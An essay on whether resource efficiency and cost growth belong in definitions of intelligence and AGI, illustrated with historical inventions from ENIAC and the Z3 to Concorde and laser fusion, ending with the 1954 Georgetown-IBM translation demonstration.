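In "Fast Thinking" (1987), Daniel Dennett argued that speed is part of intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what matters in a changing world in time to act on it is not intelligent in any practical sense. This fits many real tasks better than a formula that assumes the environment doesn't change until the system acts. A program that needs two days to forecast tomorrow's weather is useless. But the same program would finish in under five hours on a computer ten times faster, which is the difficulty with speed scores described earlier.

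Scott Aaronson is more interested in how quickly the amount of computation grows as a task gets bigger. Polynomial growth follows a formula such as n² or n³, where n is the size of the task, and exponential growth follows one such as 2^n. When n rises from 10 to 100, n² rises from 100 to 10,000, while 2^n rises from 1,024 to about 10^30.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) argues that philosophers should pay more attention to the gap between polynomial and exponential growth than to smaller or larger gaps. The gap between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on the details of the technology, and the gap between a finite and an infinite number of steps misses distinctions that people care about, such as the one between finding a solution and checking it. For example, a tornado in a junkyard would eventually assemble a 747, but the expected wait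 grows exponentially with the number of parts, whereas evolution in simulations often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially.

Aaronson applies the same idea to knowledge. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. A program could find the next prime after it in a finite number of steps, yet mathematicians would not say that they know that prime. Aaronson suggests that this is because they have an efficient way to write out the digits of the first number but no provably efficient way to find the second. The same seems true of ability, since people don't usually say that a machine can do a job if it would need longer than the age of the universe.

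Aaronson argues that because the table is finite, anyone who claims that a computer could never pass the Turing test must say something about the resources it would need. He also discusses a reply to John Searle, who had argued that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. Critics replied that a program small enough to exist would have to contain concepts and ways of learning and reasoning, since otherwise nobody could explain how such a small program passed. Aaronson finds this interesting but takes no position on whether it bears on consciousness. For general intelligence, it is enough to conclude, more modestly, that a compact program that handles a huge number of different conversations must be using patterns that many of them share.

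### Theories that begin with scarcity

Pei Wang, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", according to *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022). The system must be finite, work in real time, and be open, which means that nobody specified the content of its tasks before building it. AIXI doesn't meet this definition because it has unlimited computing power, and neither does Block's table, because its programmers foresaw every conversation.

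Legg and Hutter cite Wang's definition among those they consider superfluous or wrong, but the rat example doesn't really apply to it, because Wang doesn't rank a small brain above a large one for doing the same work. Wang holds that even a very powerful machine needs intelligence, because the demands on it have no limit and it has to decide what to spend its time on.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian start with a given machine and ask which program would perform best on it. A program is "bounded optimal" if no other program on the same machine would do better in the same environment. How much speed matters depends on the environment, since a quick, decent plan can beat a perfect one that arrives too late. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) proposes that AI could usefully be described as the study of such programs, particularly for complex tasks and reasonably powerful computers.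 Without that qualification, the description could cover a thermostat running the best possible program for its tiny chip.

Russell and Subramanian also define a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has it if, on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does as well as the best program on the original machine, however complex the tasks become. A program can therefore be ten times too slow and still qualify, as long as it doesn't fall further behind as the tasks become more complex.

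*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Ben Goertzel, 2021) offers two measures. "Pragmatic general intelligence" is a system's expected performance over a range of goals and environments. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" divides that performance by the computational effort spent on each goal, combining time, memory and energy. Suppose one system achieves 90% of its goals at 1,000 units of effort each, and another achieves 30% at 100 units each. The weaker system scores 0.003 per unit and the stronger one 0.0009, so the efficient measure rates the weaker system more than three times as intelligent. The rat example does apply here, and it seems better to report both of Goertzel's numbers than to rely on the efficient one alone.

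François Chollet's theory is about learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. It takes account of the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from what it has met before. Leaving out the weights and averages, the idea is

intelligence ≈ skill gained × difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience).

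Chollet's measure of intelligence divides by priors and experience because a developer who gives a system unlimited amounts of either can make it highly skilled at any number of tasks without making it able to generalise. Block's table is an extreme case, since its programmers supplied every reply at the start. Chollet based the ARC-AGI tests, which are sets of unfamiliar puzzles, on this idea.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

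### Efficient with what?

These theories all treat efficiency as part of intelligence, but they differ on which resource has to be used efficiently, and a system can use little of one resource and a lot of another. Chollet's formula has no term for computation. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes the learning-efficiency view as assuming unlimited data and computing power, so that only the quality of the algorithm makes a difference. A system that learned a game from three examples would do well on Chollet's measure even if it used a whole data centre for a week to do so.

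| Resource | Economical | Wasteful in another way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Learns a language from one shelf of books | Reprocesses the books for a year on a supercomputer |
| Experience | Solves an unfamiliar game in few moves | Simulates billions of moves before making each one |
| Computation | Looks up a stored answer almost instantly | Needs a vast collection of prepared examples |
| Money | Runs at night on cheap electricity | Uses ten times as much computation as a rival |

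AIXI is the most extreme example, because it may well need less experience than any other unbiased agent but needs more computation than any computer could supply. Money differs from the other resources because the amount of them it buys changes with the market. None of the theories above has a separate term for money.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) extends Chollet's measure by dividing the skill gained by the sum of four terms, for data, energy, development and time. It also multiplies the result by a factor for how well the system keeps itself going, since the paper is mainly about living things. Adding the four terms requires converting them to a common unit. Someone has to decide how many joules count as much as one training example, and different choices could rank the same systems differently.

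Efficiency also depends on when it is measured. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines "acquisition efficiency" as the useful structure a system gains divided by the physical work it spends while learning. A model that no longer learns after training has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but the paper points out that this doesn't make its intelligence zero. The distinction is much like the one between training cost and inference cost.

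*The Relativity of AGI*, a January 2026 paper by Angshul Majumdar, rejects "human-level" as a definition of AGI. It proposes calling a system an AGI only relative to four things: a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a resource budget. The budget covers computation, memory, number of samples, elapsed time and use of outside tools. The same system could therefore count as an AGI on a generous time budget but not on a tight one.

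Setting a single resource budget is clearer than arguing over whether resource use counts, but it doesn't distinguish between a program that needs three times the permitted memory and a lookup table that would need 10^1351 universes to store. Both simply fail. To tell them apart, we need to know how the required budget grows as the tasks get longer.

### Constant factors and exponential growth

Suppose two methods can do a task of n steps. The steady method costs $1,000 per step. The explosive method costs 2^n dollars, perhaps because each step offers two choices and the method tries every combination. The table shows the effect of making computing a thousand times cheaper.

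| Steps | Steady, today | Steady, later | Explosive, today | Explosive, later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $10,000 | $10 | $1,024 | $1 |
| 20 | $20,000 | $20 | $1 million | $1,000 |
| 50 | $50,000 | $50 | $1,100 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

At ten steps, the explosive method is about ten times cheaper than the steady one, so an observer who saw only a short demonstration would prefer it. At 50 steps, it is still far too expensive after a thousandfold fall in price. The steady method is too expensive for most purposes today, but the same fall would make it cheap at every length, while the explosive method could handle only about ten more steps for the same money. In Block's table, a thousandfold gain in storage would allow a conversation two characters longer.

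A system can therefore have the ability even if it needs too many resources by a constant factor, such as a thousand. Better chips or software might remove that excess. But if the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the task, that is evidence that its method doesn't generalise, and that its success on short tasks was misleading about what it could do on long ones.

In an example from Aaronson, someone puts n + 1 pigeons into n holes, so some hole must contain at least two pigeons. A program that lacks a general argument for this can check every arrangement: 15,625 for five holes, 100 billion for ten, and about 2 × 10^27 for twenty. A person who understands the reason can answer for a thousand holes as easily as for five. Researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time on problems of this kind.

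The cost of using an unreliable system can also grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose each step costs $1 and succeeds 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the whole task. If the buyer can check only the finished work and has to start again after a failure, the expected cost of a 50-step task is $50 / 0.9^50, or about $9,700. For 100 steps it is nearly $3.8 million. If the buyer can check each step and repeat only the failures, the 50-step task costs about $56 and the 100-step task about $111. These figures assume that checking is free and that mistakes are independent and reversible. The system is equally reliable at each step in both cases, so the exponential cost may come from a fault in how people use it, which a better harness might fix.

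### What growth rates leave undecided

Brute-force search is sometimes practical. A program can play perfect noughts and crosses by checking every possible game, since there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares. That is good enough for someone who only wants to play the game. *Efficiency Theory* (2011) defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than brute force, so this program would get no credit. Legg and Hutter would credit its performance, however the program achieved it.

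Block raised a harder version of this problem when he considered a definition that required an intelligent system to avoid exponential growth in its search. He asked whether the system had to avoid that growth altogether or only postpone it for long enough. If postponing it is enough, some version of his table might count as intelligent in a short test. If the system has to avoid it, people might not count as intelligent, since human thinking may also rely on methods that would become impossible on much longer tasks.

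Some problems are also exponentially hard for everyone, as far as anyone knows. No one knows a fast way to factor very large numbers, either by hand or on an ordinary computer, so a system that can't do it doesn't lack an ability that people have. It is more useful to compare the system with people on tasks whose longer versions people can do without an exponential increase in effort.

Real tasks also have a limited length, while growth rates describe what happens as the length n increases indefinitely. A running time of 1.01^n steps is exponential, but at n = 500 it is about 145 steps, whereas n² is 250,000. If n never exceeds 500, the exponential method is the better choice. Equally, better hardware could probably never make up for a constant factor of 10^30.

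Exponential and polynomial growth in cost are hard to tell apart from a few short tasks. Suppose a system costs $1, $2 and $4 on tasks of one, two and three steps. The exponential formula 2^(n−1) fits these costs exactly, and so does the polynomial (n² − n + 2)/2. For four steps, they give $8 and $7, a difference that an observer could easily attribute to noise. For twenty steps, they give $524,288 and $191.

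## Machines that worked before they were practical

Growth rates describe how a machine's cost could change as its tasks get longer or its hardware improves. For most past inventions, historians already know what happened. Several inventors had a working machine years before many people could afford or rely on it. Others built machines that worked but stayed expensive, or that did only part of the job.

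### ENIAC

ENIAC, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare with early AGI, was designed to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. The US Army ordered it in June 1943, and engineers at the University of Pennsylvania had it calculating by the end of 1945. The contract grew from $61,700 to $486,804.22, according to the U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961). The final figure is roughly $8 million in today's money. ENIAC weighed over thirty tons and used about 174 kilowatts of power, partly to run its 19,000 valves, the glass tubes that did the switching.

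ENIAC was very fast once it was set up. Weik (1961), in *The ENIAC Story*, reports that a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate a 60-second trajectory. The Army's differential analyser, a mechanical calculator, took 15 minutes, and ENIAC took 30 seconds. But technicians programmed ENIAC by plugging in cables and setting switches, and each new problem took weeks to set up and check.

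If the set-up took two 40-hour weeks, ENIAC would make up that time after calculating four trajectories compared with a person, or about 330 compared with an analyser that was already set up. A single firing table could require a few thousand trajectories, so ENIAC saved the Army a lot of time, but it might not have saved any for a scientist with one equation to solve.

ENIAC was also unreliable. Valve failures caused 90% of service interruptions, and the cooling system was inadequate for the humid Maryland summers after the Army moved the machine there in 1947. The checking routine alone took about eight hours. Better valves and a steadier power supply helped, and in its last six years ENIAC ran without trouble for about 100 hours a week, or 60% of the time.

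The most useful improvement to ENIAC made it slower. In the spring of 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann realised that engineers could wire the machine once, to obey a fixed set of numbered instructions. Programmers would then enter each new program as digits on banks of switches designed for numerical constants. *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) follows the conversion through the operators' log book. The operators gave their first adequate demonstration of the new system on 12 April 1948. By 23 April they had made no progress for a day and thought the machine might need a major overhaul. Five days later the physicist Nick Metropolis cut the clock speed from 100 to 60 kilohertz, after which the machine mostly worked, and a simulation of nuclear chain reactions finished on 10 May.

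An addition on the converted machine took 1,200 microseconds, compared with 200 before. Its users accepted the slower speed because they could now change a program by turning switches. By August 1952 they had run about 75 different problems in the new way.

The Manchester Baby, an experimental computer, ran a 17-line program on 21 June 1948. Textbooks usually give that date for the first stored program, as the Computer History Museum's *Programming the ENIAC* notes. Ferranti developed the Baby into a commercial computer, the Mark 1, and the University of Manchester's *The Ferranti Mark 1* dates the first delivery to February 1951. Lean's *Selling electronic brains* puts the price of a Mark 1 at around £3.5 million in today's money. Ferranti publicly sold nine of them in six years, mostly to universities and government establishments. Early users had to write numbers in base 32, using letters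 and punctuation marks as digits. An easier programming language arrived in 1954, and most programmers preferred it even though it slowed the machine down considerably.

In the United States, ENIAC's designers won a contract in 1946 to plan a computer for the census. The Bureau signed for the finished machine on 31 March 1951, according to the Census Bureau's *UNIVAC I*. The Army switched ENIAC off in October 1955 because it cost far more to run than its successors. The Ballistic Research Laboratories' *Analysis and Trends* (1961) counted several thousand large computers from many manufacturers. So it took about five years to get from a working electronic computer to one that a customer could buy, and about fifteen to get to thousands of them.

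ENIAC seems to have had most of its generality from the start. Its first large job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, not a firing table. But the original design tightly limited the size of programs. The accumulators, which stored and added numbers, had 240 controls between them, the multiplier had 24, and each control held one instruction. The nuclear simulation of 1948 eventually ran to about 840 instructions. These were simpler, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the original machine probably couldn't have held a program that complex. If so, the conversion increased what ENIAC could do as well as making it easier to use.

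### The Z3 and the Analytical Engine

Konrad Zuse finished the Z3 in Berlin in 1941. It read arithmetic instructions from a punched tape and took about three seconds to multiply two numbers. It lacked conditional instructions, which let a program do different things depending on a result and which most programs need. An air raid destroyed it in 1943. Zuse's next machine, the Z4, became practical enough for ETH Zurich to rent from 1950, and he added conditional instructions for the university.

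More than fifty years after Zuse built the Z3, somebody proved that it had been universal, apart from the limit on its memory. Rojas (1997), in *How to Make Zuse's Z3 a Universal Computer*, found a way to make choices using arithmetic alone. The program runs every branch, one after another, and uses a number t to cancel the effects of all but one. Suppose a memory cell holds the value a, and the current branch would change it to b. The program stores

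a × t + b × (1 − t)

in the cell instead. In the branch that the program is supposed to take, t is 0 and the cell changes to b. In every other branch t is 1 and the cell keeps its old value. If a is 7 and b is 9, for example, the cell ends up holding 9 in the right branch and 7 in the others.

The program can calculate t by arithmetic too. It subtracts the number of the current branch from the number of the branch it wants and squares the difference to get d, which is zero only if the two match. It then divides d by d − e, where e is a very small number such as 0.001. The result is 0 if the branches match and slightly more than 1 otherwise. Adding 2^16 and then subtracting it removes the excess over 1, because the Z3 didn't store enough digits to hold that excess.

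Programs also need to look up memory cells whose addresses they have calculated. The Z3 does this by reading every cell in the range and discarding all the values but one. The operator glues the ends of the tape together so that the whole program repeats. The program stops by dividing zero by zero, which makes the Z3 halt and light a lamp.

The Z3 had 64 memory cells, so a lookup over the whole memory takes 64 reads instead of one. This is a large slowdown, but it grows in proportion to the memory, not exponentially. Rojas (1998) says that nobody would program the Z3 like this in practice, and concludes that it was equivalent to a modern computer in theory but not in the way people used it.

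Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine was designed as a general-purpose computer but never finished. Babbage began designing it in 1834. It would have had a "store" for numbers, a "mill" for arithmetic, and punched cards to control them, and it could have repeated or skipped steps depending on a result. The British government had already spent about £17,000 on his earlier, simpler calculator, the Difference Engine, without getting a finished machine. When Babbage died in 1871, only a small part of the Analytical Engine had been built. A few years later, a committee of the British Association looked into completing it and advised against trying, partly because the committee couldn't estimate the cost.

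In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating section of another Babbage design, Difference Engine No. 2, using parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could have made, and it worked. This makes it more likely that the Analytical Engine would have worked too, but that design was much more complicated and nobody has tested it.

### Who noticed that they were general?

People recognised the generality of these three machines at very different times. Babbage saw that the Analytical Engine was general before he had a machine to show. In 1843 Ada Lovelace suggested that it might handle things other than numbers, and perhaps compose music. Historians still argue over her contribution, and *Where Code Comes From* denies that a famous table she published that year was a computer program, but her remark about music doesn't depend on that table.

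ENIAC's users treated it as a flexible machine almost at once, using it in 1946 for work on atomic energy as well as trajectories. But W. Barkley Fritz, who worked on it, later said that setting up each new problem on ENIAC in its original form was like designing a special-purpose computer out of its parts. Whether ENIAC was "general purpose" became important to lawyers in the patent cases of the 1960s and 1970s, and then to historians. Haigh and colleagues complain that both groups concentrated too much on the machine of 1945 and too little on what its users later turned it into.

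The Z3's generality was discovered only later. Its users in 1941 couldn't have taken advantage of it, because they would have needed a proof that didn't exist yet. This makes the Z3 a poor precedent for a system that is merely expensive, since such a system can already do the work for someone willing to pay.

Samuel Langley's Aerodrome is a less respectable example from aviation. It crashed into the Potomac twice in late 1903. In 1914 the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss modified it and got it briefly off the water, which gave the Smithsonian Institution grounds to display it as the first aeroplane "capable" of sustained flight with a person aboard. Curtiss had strengthened the machine and changed its wings, so his flights proved very little about whether the original could have flown, and the Smithsonian withdrew the claim in 1942. Anyone who credits an old machine with a new ability therefore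 needs to say which parts they changed. Rojas changed only the program, not the hardware.

### The Alto, the Star and the Macintosh

Researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto had the Alto running in 1973. It was a single-user computer with a mouse, a screen that could show a page as it would look in print, and a network connection. Within a few years it also had windows and menus. Estimates of what it cost to build range from about $10,000 to $18,000, when a new car cost around $4,000. Xerox made about 2,000 and kept most of them for its own staff and a few universities.

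Xerox began selling the Star, a descendant of its Alto, in 1981. Each workstation cost $16,595, and an office also needed a file server and a laser printer, so a useful installation could easily cost $50,000 or more. The Star was slow and sold poorly. Apple's Lisa, which worked in a similar way, cost $9,995 in 1983 and also sold poorly. The Macintosh followed in January 1984 at $2,495.

The first Macintosh had 128 kilobytes of memory, the same as an early Alto, and sold for less than a sixth of the Star's price. The lower price came largely from cheaper chips and partly from leaving out a hard disk and a proper network. Sales were disappointing after the first few months but recovered in 1985, when Apple's LaserWriter printer and the page-layout program PageMaker gave small publishers a reason to buy a Macintosh. The $6,995 printer was expensive for a household but cheap for someone who had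 been paying a typesetter. Most office workers got windows and a mouse only after Microsoft released Windows 3.0 in 1990.

The Alto had the defining ability from its early years. In the mid-1970s, a writer could use one to lay out a document on the screen and print it.

Bill Buxton, a designer and researcher who had worked at the same laboratory, argued in a 2008 BusinessWeek column that this slow progress, which he called the "long nose" of innovation, is normal. He wrote that ideas in computing take about 20 years to grow from first demonstrations into large businesses, so anything that will matter in the next ten years is probably at least ten years old already. The mouse took longer, becoming ubiquitous about thirty years after Douglas Engelbart and Bill English built the first one in the mid-1960s.

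Buxton's figure is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it depends heavily on the choice of start and end dates. The Macintosh came 11 years after the Alto, and Windows 3.0 came 17 years after it. Counting from Engelbart's public demonstration in 1968 to Windows 95 gives 27 years. All of these choices are defensible, so someone who expected the answer to be 20 could find dates to fit.

### Steam, flight and solar cells

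Thomas Newcomen's steam engine began pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands, in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Steam for the next stroke then had to reheat the cylinder, which wasted most of the fuel.

In about 1769, the engineer John Smeaton measured the efficiency of steam engines around Newcastle. On average, they did about 5.6 million foot-pounds of work for each 84-pound bushel of coal (a foot-pound is the work needed to lift one pound by one foot). The heat in that much coal is equivalent to roughly 850 million foot-pounds, so the engines turned about 0.7% of it into work. Coal-mine owners could tolerate this waste because they burned small coal that they could hardly sell, but it was a bigger problem for tin mines in Cornwall, which had to bring their coal in by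 sea.

James Watt fixed the worst of the waste by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. His first full-size engines began running in 1776. Cornish mines were among his best customers, and he and his partner Matthew Boulton charged them a third of the value of the coal the engines saved. In the 1780s Watt also adapted the engine to turn a shaft, and mills began to use it.

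Newcomen's engine had a market from its first year but took about seventy years to become a general source of power. It could pump water in 1712, but its jerky up-and-down motion made it unsuitable for driving machinery to spin cotton. Whether it already had the defining ability of a steam engine depends on which of these uses defines one.

Norvig has also compared AGI to the Wright brothers' flights at Kitty Hawk, in a LinkedIn remark that the Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig* reproduces. He wrote that powered flight arrived there in 1903, although aviation was not "solved". The brothers made four flights on 17 December, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. A gust of wind then wrecked the aircraft. It had carried one person, lying down, with almost no power to spare.

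By October 1905 the Wrights could fly for 39 minutes and cover 24 miles. The US Army bought an aircraft from them in 1909 for $30,000, including a bonus for speed. Passenger service took longer to become profitable. In 1914 a locally subsidized airline in Florida ran scheduled flights across Tampa Bay for $5 a passenger, but it closed after four months. American airlines of the 1920s depended largely on government payments for carrying mail. The Douglas DC-3 entered service in 1936, which was 33 years after the Wrights' first flight at Kitty Hawk. C. R. Smith, the president of American Airlines, credited it with being the first aircraft that could make money from passengers alone. He was not a neutral judge, because he had helped to commission it, but historians generally agree that it changed the economics of flying.

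The Wrights had the defining ability in 1903 because they could control the aircraft. In 1890, the French engineer Clément Ader had got a steam-powered machine barely off the ground for about 50 metres. But he had no adequate way to steer or balance it, and a stronger engine would not have solved that problem. A spectator could easily have thought the two machines had achieved the same thing. Many people instead underrated the Wrights, and *Scientific American* was still openly doubting their long flights in January 1906.

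The solar cell is the simplest of these cases. In April 1954, Daryl Chapin, Calvin Fuller and Gerald Pearson of Bell Labs announced a silicon cell that turned about 6% of the sunlight falling on it into electricity. Chapin later calculated that, at $286 per watt, the five kilowatts he thought a home might need would have cost $1.43 million.

Vanguard 1, a satellite the United States launched in March 1958, had a solar-powered transmitter that needed only about five thousandths of a watt, supplied by six small groups of cells. A second transmitter, powered by a battery, failed within months, while the solar one lasted until 1964. In the 1970s, cheaper cells were used on offshore platforms, navigation buoys and other places where changing a battery meant sending a boat. Solar power didn't compete widely with ordinary power stations until the 2010s, nearly sixty years after the solar cell was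 announced.

Solar cells have always been able to turn sunlight into electricity. Commercial panels now convert a little over 20% of sunlight, three or four times the share in 1954, but the price per watt has fallen by a factor of well over a thousand.

### Buyers who could stand the cost

Each of these machines found early users who didn't mind its main fault.

| Technology | First shown | First use that could bear the cost | Wider use | Ability at the start |
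| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam engine | 1712 | 1712, draining coal mines | 1780s, driving mills | Pumping only |
| Powered flight | 1903 | 1909, US Army | 1936, passenger airlines | Controlled flight with no payload |
| Electronic computer | 1945 | 1945, weapons research | 1951, first sales | Varied calculations, within tight limits |
| Silicon solar cell | 1954 | 1958, satellites | 2010s, grid electricity | Complete |
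| The Alto's way of working | 1973 | 1985, desktop publishing | 1990, office computers | Nearly complete |

The first use came within 12 years in every case, and immediately in two. Wider use took from six to about 70 years, so the date of first use is a poor guide to when wider use will follow.

The early users had different reasons to use these machines. Coal mines had nearly free fuel. Vanguard needed so little power that even a very high price per watt added little to the cost of the satellite. Los Alamos had calculations that nobody could finish by hand in a reasonable time, so it often had no practical alternative to ENIAC. In the earlier formula for a solved task, the machine's cost can stay the same while the price of the alternative varies by buyer. For example, a system that is too expensive when an expert charges $120 is worth buying where no expert will come for less than $5,000.

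Sales to a niche market can also pay for improvement. Each batch of solar cells for buoys and satellites gave manufacturers practice, which started a learning curve. But the niche has to be large enough, or the money has to come from somewhere else. The Alto's successors benefited from chips that other industries were already paying to make cheaper, and I doubt that sales of the Star alone could have paid for that.

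### Concorde and laser fusion

Concorde clearly worked as a supersonic airliner, but it never served more than a niche market. The Anglo-French aircraft first flew in March 1969, carried its first paying passengers in January 1976 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, less than half the usual time. It did this reliably enough to stay in service for 27 years.

The British and French governments expected to spend £150–170 million developing Concorde and spent more than £1 billion. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy it in 1973, and in the end only British Airways and Air France flew it, with seven aircraft each. British Airways made an operating profit from it in the 1980s, after taxpayers had absorbed the development costs. That profit was enough to keep the existing aircraft flying but far too small to pay for a new model.

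Much of Concorde's expense came from drag. At twice the speed of sound, its wings produced only about seven pounds of lift for each pound of drag. A Boeing 747 managed about seventeen at its own cruising speed and spread its fuel bill over several times as many seats. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms, which ruled out many of the best routes. Engineers got rid of ENIAC's worst expense by replacing valves with transistors, but they have found no comparable way to avoid the drag of supersonic flight.

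Supersonic passenger flight may still become practical. Boom Supersonic, an American company, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025 and hopes to build an airliner. If it succeeds at a price that ordinary travellers can pay, Concorde will count as a very slow success rather than a failure.

People disagree about what the National Ignition Facility in California has demonstrated. It fires 192 laser beams at a small capsule of hydrogen fuel. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules of energy to the target, and the fusion reactions released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of about 1.5. It was the first time a laboratory fusion experiment had released more energy than went into the target.

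The lasers, however, drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce those 2.05. A power station has to count all of that, and it also loses energy when it turns heat into electricity. Let η be the share of the grid electricity that reaches the target as laser light, G the gain at the target, and k the share of the heat that becomes electricity. The station breaks even when

η × G × k = 1.

In the 2022 shot, the laser's efficiency η was about 0.007. A generator with a typical efficiency k of 0.4 would have returned about 0.4% of the electricity used. In April 2025 the laboratory reported 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from a similar laser pulse, a gain of just over 4, which would return a little over 1%.

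Some of the shortfall comes from old equipment. The facility's designers chose its lasers for research on nuclear weapons and gave little weight to how much electricity they used. Newer lasers might reach an η of 0.15, which would cut the gain needed to break even from about 370 to about 17. Selling power at a profit would require a much higher gain. A power station would also have to fire several times a second, while the facility fires a full shot about once a day. Each target also costs thousands of dollars, while a release of 8.6 megajoules would make about one kilowatt-hour of electricity, worth perhaps 10 or 20 cents.

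The ignition facility has shown that a laser can ignite fusion fuel, and that result will stand even if fusion power never arrives. It has not shown that a laser can generate electricity, though a headline such as "more energy out than in" makes it sound as if it has and the process is merely expensive. Whether a machine has done a job depends on which parts of the job the measurement left out. Concorde did the whole job, while the facility's measurement left out most of a power station.

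### The cases that nobody lists

People cite ENIAC, the Wright Flyer and the solar cell in arguments like these because those inventions are famous, and they are famous because they led to practical versions. They are therefore nearly useless for estimating how often an impractical machine becomes practical.

A list of machines that worked before they became cheap doesn't show how often such machines become cheap. Suppose inventors have demonstrated 100 machines that worked but cost too much. If 10 of them later became cheap, a writer looking for precedents would list those 10. If 90 did, the writer would list the 10 best known, and the list would look the same. A longer list doesn't help if the additions are chosen the same way. Adding Concorde and fusion, as this section does, doesn't help much either, because they are famous exceptions and weren't picked at random.

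The lists do refute the claim that a machine can't be important if it is expensive, slow and always breaking down, since ENIAC is a counterexample.

Waiting times have a related problem, because they are known only for machines that became practical. Imagine ten machines, all first shown 40 years ago. Five became practical, after 10, 20, 20, 20 and 30 years, and the other five are still impractical. The average wait among the successes is 20 years, much like Buxton's figure. But the median for all ten is halfway between the fifth-shortest wait, 30 years, and the sixth, which is already more than 40. It must therefore be more than 35 years, and it has no upper limit because the other five may never become practical.

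Hindsight probably also affects how we judge whether the ability was there at the start. Knowing what followed makes it easier to say that the Wrights had solved the essential problem in 1903. If no one had built a better aircraft, historians might well describe their 59-second flight as a curiosity, much like Ader's.

A fairer method is to choose the cases by date, before looking at what happened to them. The 1964 New York World's Fair would be a good source. Visitors could see AT&T's Picturephone, and a public video call from New York to Washington cost $16 for three minutes that summer. AT&T gave up on it in the 1970s, but video calls eventually became almost free, over networks that the company hadn't designed for them. Visitors could also watch a man fly with a Bell Rocket Belt, which worked but carried only enough fuel for about 21 seconds. More than sixty years later, hardly anyone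 uses a rocket belt for transport. Two exhibits are too few to show how often working machines become practical, but someone with the fair's full catalogue could work out a rate in a few months.

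## Earlier AI demonstrations and what became of them

AI researchers have shown machines to reporters and sponsors since the 1950s, and audiences have often misjudged what they saw. In the six cases below, everyday use was delayed by cost, speed, reliability or packaging (how people had to operate the system), or because the machine lacked the ability it seemed to have. All six are famous, so they have the same selection problem as the steam engine and the Wright Flyer.

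### Georgetown–IBM translation, 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations almost at once. One translation read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page. The computer, an IBM 701, took up about as much floor space as a tennis court and rented for $15,000 a month.

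*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a very limited program. Its dictionary held 250 Russian stems and endings, with at most two English equivalents for each, and its six rules could examine only neighbouring words and endings. For example, the dictionary gave both "coal" and "angle" for the stem *ugl-*. The program chose "angle" if the next ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule swapped two adjacent words to turn *gyeneral mayor* into "major general".

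Leon Dostert and Paul Garvin of Georgetown University chose sentences that suited these rules. Most of the 60 or so were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes" and "Gasoline is obtained out of crude oil". None was a question, contained a negative or had a second clause. The dictionary stored phrases such as "is determined" whole, so the program did not have to handle Russian verb endings. Reporters preferred the 20 or so sentences on other subjects, which were more varied, but Hutchins concludes that Garvin had designed dictionary entries and codes specifically for them.

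The 1954 Georgetown translation demonstration was genuine. With a larger vocabulary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same kinds, but it could not have grown into a general translator. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 method for a few months and then abandoned it.

Dostert was much more hopeful in public. He forecast that in five years, perhaps three, machine translation might be achieved in important areas of several languages. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature might need as many as 100 rules. One writer at the time called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk" flight, meaning only a small beginning. Even this comparison was generous, because the Georgetown group had to start again instead of improving its original design as the Wrights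 had.

Ten years later, three US government agencies asked for an independent review. ALPAC, a committee of scientists and linguists, published it as *Language and Machines* (1966). It concluded that "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text", taking machine translation to mean useful output without human editing. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct them. The corrected versions took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

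ALPAC also cited a study of how well readers understood translated Russian papers. In physics, readers of uncorrected machine translations worked 21% more slowly and scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of human translations. After an editor corrected the machine translations, the comprehension gap fell from 29% to 13% in physics, but only from 25% to 23% in the earth sciences.

The committee printed extracts from four systems' translations of the same article on space biology. One system translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Another often printed several possible meanings for a word, such as "state/condition/position", for the reader to choose from. A passage with ten such words and three choices for each has 59,049 possible readings. A reader who knows biology can rule out nearly all of them, but is then doing much of the translation.

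ALPAC pointed out that the 1954 program's translations were more readable than the output of later systems, and called early results of that kind "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins considers the comparison unfair, because the 1954 program was a showcase built for a small set of sentences, while the later systems had to handle whatever an author had written. He is right about the later systems, but sponsors in 1954 had no easy way to tell a showcase from a program that could translate any text.

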